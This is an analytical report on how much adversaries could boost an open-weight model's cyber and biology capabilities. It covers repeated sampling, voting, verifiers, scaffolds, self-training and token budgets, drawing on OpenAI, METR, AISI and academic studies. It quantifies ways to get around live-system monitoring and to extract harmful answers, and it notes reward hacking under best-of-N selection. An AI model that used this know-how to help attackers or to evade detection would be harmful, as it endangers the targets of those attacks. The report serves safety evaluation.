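According to a figure caption in the paper, reaching 50% would take hundreds of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 367 for 75%. When α is 1 or less, the formula implies that reaching 50% takes at most half as many attempts as reaching 75%, or about 184. The estimate of 367 is best read as a sign that plain repetition helps slowly, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

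The adversary OpenAI had in mind could have afforded 367 attempts per challenge. At an illustrative $1 each, they would cost $367, a trivial part of a seven-figure budget.

### Scaling laws for repeated sampling

Most of the theory on this subject goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, also called pass@k. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

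Sampling a weaker model repeatedly could also be cheaper than using a better model once. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the repairs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a curve of this form, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the test:

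coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

If b is 0.3 and a model solves 20% of problems with one attempt, it would solve about 45% with ten, 67% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. But the Pythia models, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

The average success rate rises slowly with more attempts because the problems differ in difficulty. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks much faster than the average failure rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this faster rate for individual problems. The model soon solves the easy problems, and further progress depends on a minority with tiny success rates.

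The value of b depends on how many of these very hard problems a test contains. If it has none, the slow curve disappears. In one test, for example, Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, and its average failure rate fell faster than the formula predicts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* distinguishes the same two patterns in a 2026 proof adapted from Schaeffer and colleagues.

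This suggests another explanation for OpenAI's α. Suppose a model solves half the challenges in 40% of its attempts and the other half in 0.2%, and all attempts are independent. Its average single-attempt score is about 20%, and it would need about 350 attempts per challenge to reach 75%, close to OpenAI's estimate. The curve would look as if attempts resembled one another, but the cause would be the mixture of easy and hard challenges.

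The two explanations have different consequences for an adversary. If the model keeps repeating one mistake, changing the prompt or scaffold might stop this and save hundreds of attempts. If half the challenges are very hard, changes that only add variety will help less. The average also describes neither the easy nor the hard challenges well. In the example, an adversary would have at least a 75% chance of solving an easy challenge within three attempts, but would need almost 700 for the same chance on a hard one.

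Several groups have tried to forecast success at large k from small samples. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that such lines often predicted success rates above 100%. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues did better but consistently underestimated success at large k, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

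Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how difficulty varies across problems. They assumed that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and chose the curve that best fit the number of successes on each problem. They also made most of their attempts on the problems the model had solved least often, because those determine the results at large k. Their forecasts were the closest to the results from 10,000 real attempts per problem.

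OpenAI could use the same approach on its professional challenges, making fewer attempts at those the model solves easily and many more at those it has never solved. But the forecasts would assume that every attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success, so they wouldn't cover an adversary who learns from failures. Kazdan and colleagues also made only 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not measure success rates below one in 10,000.

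An adversary can vary the request as well as repeat it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic using questions meant to draw out instructions for making dangerous substances. They measured how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each question, fitted a trend to the ten most effective questions, and extended the trend to much larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

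That would be useful for spotting a risk that a small test had missed, but it is imprecise for a release decision. When success is rare, a tenfold error in its probability means a tenfold error in the number of attempts an adversary needs. The forecasts were less prone to false reassurance than a simpler method, underestimating how effective the most effective question would be 34% of the time, compared with 72%.

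### Targets that allow many attempts

Hundreds of attempts are useful only if the target permits them. Wallace and colleagues thought that 367 attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but that needing so many would probably deter a group trying to stay hidden on a live system.

Wei and colleagues also distinguish, in more detail, between targets that an adversary can reset and targets that it can't. An adversary with a copy of a program can restore it after each failure, or attack many identical copies at once. A live login page, however, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a website may block the attacker's address. Their model of an attack therefore gives the adversary k attempts at a target that can be reset and only one at a target that can't.

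Real live targets often fall somewhere in between. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the adversary out. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, the adversary has about a 17% chance of succeeding, however many attempts the budget allows. Against a target that can be reset, 367 attempts at the same success rate would give a 97% chance. If only one failure in 1,000 raises the alarm, the chance against the live target rises to 91%, so a live system offers much less protection when its monitoring is poor.

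A live target may not always limit an adversary to a few attempts, because its monitoring can be poor. AISI set AI agents to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the real ones. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event, though this was only one product in one exercise.

Wei and colleagues point out that an adversary who has studied a live target could build an imitation of it and improve the agent on it before making the real attempt. Attempts on the imitation don't count against the limit, though they help only as far as the imitation is accurate.

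The other requirement is that the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Hackers usually know when they have gained access or recovered hidden information, and Wei and colleagues argue that this makes cybersecurity unusually well suited to repeated attempts. They also found that rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating the same prompt, so pass@k can understate what an adversary could do with the same number of tries.

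In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps a model to know whether its answers are correct. The AISI team let six closed models submit up to 999 answers within one long attempt. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct; in the other, it was told only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission improved scores on all five main benchmarks, and the feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

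They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total computation. Splitting the computation worked best on plain question-answering and worst on tasks where the model uses tools and its earlier actions change the environment, such as programming in a terminal. On such tasks, an adversary might do better with a few long attempts than with 367 short ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, likewise reports higher success rates when evaluators allow more computation.

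Few answers in biology can be checked quickly. A laboratory experiment can show that a protocol failed, but it takes time, materials and skill, so testing hundreds of candidate answers that way is impractical. Someone asking a model for help with a protocol would usually have to choose among its answers before trying any of them.

### When the selector makes mistakes

Brown and colleagues showed that repeated sampling can produce correct answers that an adversary then fails to select. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best method they tried for choosing a final answer without knowing the solution improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

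Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain why more attempts can't fix this. Suppose the adversary runs the model until a verifier accepts an answer. If each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

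The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If the chance that an attempt is correct (p) and the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer (f) are both 5%, the accepted answer is correct only 51% of the time, even with an unlimited budget. A model that is right 60% of the time on its first try would do better. Reducing f to 1% raises the 51% to 84%, and a perfect verifier (f = 0) raises it to 100%.

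To test this on real programs, Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from two programming benchmarks as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. In many cases, a weak model could not match a strong model's single attempt, no matter how many attempts it made.

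More attempts could even make results worse, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and an answer that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When the researchers included a penalty for wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. If the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the benefit of a correct one, not using a weak model at all could be better. The same tradeoff applies to an adversary who would waste months on a faulty protocol or reveal an operation with a faulty attack.

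A selector that ranks answers can fail in a different way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the choice as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups of scores follow bell curves and the scores of wrong answers vary more, a large enough sample will contain a wrong answer that scores above all the correct ones, even if correct answers score higher on average.

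In that case, accuracy first rises with the number of candidates and then falls. Yano and colleagues give a rough turning point:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w measure how much each group varies. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point is at about seven candidates. If it is 1.25, the turning point is at about 3,000. An evaluator who stopped at 100 candidates would see a warning in the first case and steady progress in the second.

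Even when selection eventually favors correct answers, accuracy approaches 100% much more slowly with an imperfect selector than with a perfect one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses a simpler model in which an answer's score has a fixed correlation with its true quality, so the gain from selection is proportional to that correlation. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the selector achieved 50.2% of the gain from a perfect one. This model leaves out the reversal that Yano and colleagues describe, because it assumes the score remains just as informative among the highest-scoring answers.

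*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports both gains and losses from giving a selector more possible robot movements to choose from. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect selector. But on one group of tasks with a faulty selector, the share fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

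Better selectors can recover some of the loss. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare finished attempts in pairs and rate each on a 20-point scale. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, because taking the most likely rating often produced ties. They also repeated each comparison several times. The table shows the results in per cent.

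| Test | Attempts per task | Average single attempt | Attempt chosen by the selector | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (tasks in a terminal) | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 1 from each of three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

The selector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, achieved 38% of the possible gain on the first test and 25% on the second. It is much less capable than GPT-5.5, so an adversary with a stronger selector might achieve more. On tasks without a reliable check, reporting only pass@k will overstate what this adversary can do, while reporting only single attempts will probably understate it.

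### Internal best-of-k

At each step of a hacking challenge, Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss propose k possible next commands or other tool calls and then choose the best without outside help. This improved its performance by at most four percentage points and left it below o3.

Raising a model's reliability from 90% to 92% per step would increase its chance of finishing a 20-step task from 12% to 19%. The small overall gain therefore suggests that when gpt-oss picked from several options, its pick was little better than the option it gave when it produced only one.

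A model that misjudges how long a command will take when proposing a step may well make the same mistake when choosing among the proposed steps. The options may also have been too similar for the choice to matter. The model chooses before the results are available, so it gets none of the feedback that makes repeated attempts at a resettable target so effective.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that using a separate language model as a judge, or a combination of several models, to choose among the attempts could raise performance further.

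## Majority voting among independent answers

Consensus@k is a simple way to use repeated attempts when the adversary can't tell which one succeeded, as with most biology questions. They run the model k times independently on the same question and submit the most common answer.

The method is better known as self-consistency, the name Wang and colleagues gave it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They sampled 40 answers to each question, each with its own written reasoning, and compared the most common final answer with the one the model gave when it always chose the most likely next word. Voting improved arithmetic scores for all four models they tested. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

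OpenAI later used voting in its tests of dangerous capabilities. It reported that GPT-4o scored 69% at consensus@10 on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, the multiple-choice biology test it later used for gpt-oss. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that OpenAI reported o3's multiple-choice biology scores at consensus@32.

Voting can still bring large gains on newer models. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) took five answers per question from each of two small models. On GSM8K, voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 87.1% to 94.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 73.9% to 87.3%.

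### Two-option questions

Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability p each time. If k is odd and the answers are independent, the majority is right with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, i) counts combinations, as in the formula for pass@k. With five votes and p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%. With p = 0.4, the same sum comes to 32%.

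| Votes | Question with p = 60% | Question with p = 40% | Test with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

Gains on easier questions and losses on harder ones cancel out, so the test score stays at 50% however many votes the evaluator takes. But the model's answers to individual questions become much more predictable.

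On a less symmetrical test, the score can rise and then fall as votes are added. If the model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, it scores 62.5% with one answer, 67% with five votes, 65% with 25 and 58% with 101. Accuracy on the easier questions reaches nearly 100% after a few votes, while accuracy on the harder ones falls slowly toward zero. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which voting followed this pattern. An evaluator who tried only one number of votes could therefore misjudge the whole curve.

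### More than two options

With several options, the right answer can win without a majority if it is more likely than each wrong answer (*Slim-SC*, 2025). If the model picks the right option 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over four wrong ones, each wrong option gets 17.5% and the right answer will win a large enough vote. If one wrong option gets 40%, the right answer will lose such a vote, even if the model still picks it 30% of the time.

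*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two most common answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. On a two-option question where each answer has a 60% chance of being correct, about 65 votes give a 95% chance that the majority is right. If each answer has a 51% chance, about 6,800 votes are needed.

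More votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that when the most common answer is wrong, the chance that the vote selects the right one falls exponentially as votes are added. With enough votes, the score on a test therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

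*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling. The paper measures it using 256 public attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting among about 64 attempts raised this to 45%, and adding more made little difference. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, so for almost half of the problems the model produced the right answer but a vote would not select it.

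The model was right in more than half its attempts on only 20% of these problems. Over half of the voted score therefore came from problems where the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered. Mathematics problems allow many different wrong answers, which favours voting. A multiple-choice test has only a few options, and test writers often make the wrong ones tempting.

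### OpenAI's flat curve

Wallace and colleagues tried consensus@k on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting and found that increasing k did not improve the score. They present the result in a chart but do not state the scores or the largest k in the text. The largest k matters because even 32 votes would change little on questions where the top two answers are almost equally likely.

The cancellation in the two-option example is one possible explanation. Another is that the model lacked facts it needed, so it repeated the same mistake or guessed. The table shows how each could produce a flat score of 76%, which is about what the fine-tuned model scored according to the unofficial readings of OpenAI's charts. The examples use 100 questions, and the guessing example assumes four options.

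| Explanation | How the model answers | Effect of many votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses cancel | Always right on 52 questions, right 60% of the time on 24 and 40% of the time on 24 | 24 questions improve and 24 get worse |
| Missing knowledge, same mistake each time | Always right on 76 questions, always gives the same wrong answer on 24 | No question changes |
| Missing knowledge, random guesses | Always right on 68 questions, guesses on 32 | About 8 of the 32 guesses are right, as with single answers |

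To tell these apart, an evaluator would need to know how often the model chose each option on each question. With 64 answers per question, the margin of error on an option chosen 60% of the time is about 12 percentage points, which is usually enough to distinguish 60% from 40%. OpenAI has not published these counts.

An evaluator could not tell from the counts alone whether the model favoured a wrong answer because it lacked a fact or because it reasoned badly from facts it knew. The evaluator could supply the relevant fact and see whether the answer changed. The earlier gain from browsing suggests that missing facts caused at least some of the model's errors on this test.

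Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected this kind of data for two other models, drawing 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average score only from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, and it lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Accuracy fell by more than 45 points on some questions and rose by 66 or more on a few. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to confirm the result, Qwen's average stayed at 31.8% with voting, which shows that large gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in the average.

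These models were much weaker than gpt-oss, and Llama's single-answer score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The result shows that cancellation can happen on hard science questions, but not that it happened in OpenAI's test.

An adversary who could identify the questions where voting helps would do better by voting only on those. Bahuguna estimated that always choosing the best number of votes for each question would add roughly 10 to 14 points to the single-answer scores. But using the agreement among a few initial answers to make that choice did no better than voting on every question. Even on the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only about half the time.

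OpenAI's flat curve is a good reason to use the single-answer score as the estimate for majority voting on Tacit Knowledge questions, at least within the range of k that OpenAI tested. Wallace and colleagues take the result to suggest that consensus is not an effective way to draw out more capability. That is reasonable for this test, but the result doesn't show that other uses of computing power would also fail. Longer reasoning or more searches could change the model's most common answer, whereas voting only identifies it.

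There is little biology evidence on this point. METR had asked OpenAI to show how scores on its biology and cyber tests changed with more computation at the time of use, but the published study's only such chart for biology is the one for Tacit Knowledge. OpenAI also declined a reviewer's recommendation to apply best-of-N selection to all its evaluations, partly because it expected limited gains. The flat voting curve is weak evidence for that expectation, because a good selector can choose a right answer that would lose a vote.

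### Judges, debate and mixtures of models

A language model acting as a judge can choose an answer that only one attempt produced. This could help on the questions where voting fails, if the judge can recognise the right answer. If it lacks the same facts as the model that wrote the answers, it may choose the same wrong answers. Wallace and colleagues did not test a judge on the biology questions.

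The adversary can also give more weight to answers in which the model is more confident. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes methods that do this, and anyone with the model's weights can read the probability it assigns to each word. But Bahuguna found that when Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same GPQA question, it was about as confident in the wrong ones as in the right ones, so weighting its votes by confidence would have improved the results little.

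In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote among five copies. The table gives their scores in per cent, with debate run for two rounds and every copy seeing all the others' answers.

| Model and test | Single answer | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
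| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven tests | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, professional medicine | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of seven tests | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Voting alone did better on average for both models. Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each copy moves toward the answers it sees. On average, copies switch from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong, so debate leaves average accuracy unchanged. They improved debate by changing the procedure to give right answers more influence. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) also notes that debating models may converge on a wrong answer.

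The medicine questions are the closest of these tests to biology. Voting added less than one point on them for Qwen but more than seven for Llama, so it can help with factual questions as well as mathematics.

Voting among different models has a better chance of correcting a mistake that one model makes consistently, because repeated answers from a single model such as gpt-oss all draw on the same knowledge. The human baseline on Tacit Knowledge shows how much combining people who know different things can help. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, 23 points above the median expert's score of 57% reported in OpenAI's o1 system card.

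According to Wallace and colleagues, the open-weight model Kimi K2 performed about as well on this test as the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so an adversary would have had at least one comparable model to combine with it. If three models each scored 76% and their errors were independent, at least two would be right on 85% of the questions, which is above the experts' consensus. If all three missed the same questions, their majority vote would still score 76%.

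Real models fall somewhere in between. Bay and Yearick use a standard formula from survey research for the number of independent votes that n related ones are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. They cite a study of nine models used as judges in which ρ was about 0.39, so the nine were worth only about two independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. The correlation on biology questions could be higher or lower, and Wallace and colleagues did not test a combination of models.

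### Written answers

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a letter or a number, but with written answers, somebody first has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Suppose four of ten answers identify the real fault in a protocol, each in different words, while three give a wrong diagnosis in identical words. A program that counts only exact matches would pick the wrong diagnosis, because it would get three votes and each correct answer would get only one.

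An adversary could have a language model group the answers by meaning before counting them. This adds a source of error, because the model may split the votes for the right answer if it groups too strictly, or combine answers that differ in an important detail if it groups too loosely. The problem is worse for a long plan, where two attempts may agree on most steps and differ on the one that matters. Voting on each step separately could produce a plan whose steps don't work together.

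Three of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests ask for written answers, and Wallace and colleagues report no voting results for any of them.

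## How large the gap is for a given budget

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured how much a very small budget can improve an open-weight model's hacking ability. They allowed eight GPU-hours, such as eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They also ruled out outside help, so the model could be improved using only its own attempts and whether each had succeeded.

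The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. The team tested it on InterCode CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges from a competition for high-school students. They dropped ten that the agent had no way of solving, mostly because the competition's servers had gone offline. They used 54 for development and held back 36 for the final test. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test set with one attempt at each challenge and up to 20 rounds per attempt.

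Two of the five methods only use more computation, either by running the agent again after a failure or by allowing it more rounds within a run. In prompt refinement, the model reads the transcript of its latest failure and writes brief advice, with one thing to stop doing and up to three to try. The next attempt starts with that advice added to the task description.

The other two methods change the agent before the attack. For self-training, the team ran the agent once on the 54 development challenges and trained the model to imitate the 33 successful runs. For workflow refinement, the model repeatedly rewrote the part of the scaffold's code that controls each round, and the team tested every version on the same challenges.

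Within the budget, the best method raised the score from 58% to a little over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. This compares the score from many attempts with the score from one. The table shows the two cases separately, as the percentage of the 36 test challenges solved, calculated from the study's counts of failures. The starting score varies because the study gives two averages for the same unmodified agent.

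| Method | Attempts at each challenge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 10 | 58.1 | 80.6 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 55.0 | 81.4 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Workflow refinement, second version | 1 | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| Self-training, 5 passes through the data | 1 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Self-training, 10 passes through the data | 1 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Ten plain attempts produce almost all of the headline gain. Prompt refinement finishes less than one point ahead of them, and its largest lead is 2.4 points, after five attempts. Each refined attempt also takes more compute, so eight GPU-hours allow 15 refined attempts or 33 plain ones. Wei and colleagues judge refinement the more dangerous method at equal compute, but they made only 12 runs per challenge by default, which is too few to measure what 33 plain attempts would achieve.

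When the target allows only one attempt, the largest gain is 8 points, from workflow refinement, or 5 points if the higher starting score is correct. Most of that gain came from better use of the scaffold. The original agent lost an average of 2.9 challenges per run by writing commands in a format the software couldn't read, and 1.3 by submitting wrong flags. The second workflow eliminated both kinds of failure, although more runs then reached the limit on rounds. The search for better workflows was noisy, and each of the 36 challenges is worth 2.8 points.

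The study's evidence on self-training is inconsistent. According to its text, the version trained for five passes beat the original at every number of attempts, but the failure counts show it doing slightly worse with one attempt. The differences are under two points in either direction, so the study doesn't establish that training on 33 examples improved the model's performance with one attempt.

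Longer self-training had a clearer drawback. After ten passes, the model scored higher than the original with one attempt on the development challenges, but it solved fewer challenges when both had many attempts, on both the development and test sets. Its answers had become less varied. Failures in which it repeated the same response until it ran out of rounds doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8 per run. An adversary who self-trains a model therefore gets less from repeated attempts. They could also make only about three attempts, because self-training uses 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours.

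Gains on high-school challenges may not carry over to harder ones. With 20 rounds, the same agent solved about 6.5% of Cybench and 3.3% of another university-level set, and allowing 30 rounds changed both scores by less than half a percentage point. Wei and colleagues describe their methods as a small sample of what an adversary could try, since they did not use a browser or reinforcement learning.

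### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test and a gain of ten points on a test of general knowledge are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

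1. Measure the score p of a model that took training compute C.
2. Measure its score p* with the technique added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They took the scores from published papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often calculate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests is more than 20.

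Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain of more than 5, and several exceeded 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. At the illustrative price of $4.2 million for training gpt-oss-120b, 1% would be $42,000, which a small company could easily afford. Some techniques were free to set up but expensive to run. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests but made each answer about ten times as expensive. Using a trained verifier to choose among 100 candidate solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test but made each answer 200 times as expensive.

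Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative as a group. The gains also apply only to particular tasks, whereas more training compute tends to improve performance generally. A model that gets a compute-equivalent gain of 20 from a calculator is less capable overall than one trained with 20 times the compute.

These figures are a poor guide to what an adversary could add to a current model, because developers now build many of the same techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their models before release. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pre-training to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. gpt-oss already has that kind of gain when it is downloaded, which raises its default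 score and leaves less for an adversary to add.

### What remains after the developer's own training

METR (2024) measured this effect on several versions of GPT-4, using 195 tasks in programming, research, question-answering and a little cybersecurity. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the computation a model uses while running is usually measured in tokens.) In a simple scaffold, the raw model, fresh from pre-training, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%. Calculated from unrounded scores, the gain was 26 percentage points, about as much as METR saw from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

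METR itself then tried to improve on the June 2023 version. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and adjusted the prompts. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

METR spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so the 5% may be too low and the 26-point gain too large. The 8-point gain may underestimate what an adversary could add, because METR had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's restricted service, which allowed only supervised training. Someone with the weights could do much more. The tasks were also close to what OpenAI had already trained the model to do, and METR thought dangerous skills might have more room for improvement.

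Two years later, METR found even less to gain from better scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to a set level. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

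The commercial scaffolds were at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR had also matched its own scaffolds to the models, using the simple one for Opus 4.5 and the elaborate one for GPT-5 because each model did better that way. The comparison therefore shows that replacing one good scaffold with another gains little.

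Replacing a poor scaffold can gain a lot more. On the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's own scores on this benchmark also rose significantly when it upgraded the scaffold, software environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* results page. The models hadn't changed, so the earlier scores had been too low.

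### Larger token budgets

The AISI study of inference compute (McFadyen et al.) compared commonly used token limits with much larger ones. The gains below are averages over six closed models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
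| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks are small mostly because their usual token limit is already high. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improves performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. HealthBench is different, because its scores stopped rising early even though its usual limit is tiny. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

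Part of the gain comes from allowing more than one answer, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, more tokens raised the score by 15.5 points with feedback on correctness and by 8.3 points without it. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most of the benchmarks.

The largest effects are in cybersecurity. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on its narrow hacking exercises that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. A run at the higher limit was still cheap. In earlier tests with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60.

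Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. As a result, the upward trend in cyber time horizons over the past year looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. METR's fourfold increase in Opus 4.5's token budget had little effect, but it started from 8 million tokens and used mostly software tasks, so both findings can be right.

### How the unit changes the impression

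With D and E again standing for the scores before and after elicitation, here as shares between 0 and 1, there are three simple ways to express the gap:

- gain in percentage points = 100 × (E − D)
- relative gain = (E − D) / D
- share of errors removed = (E − D) / (1 − D)

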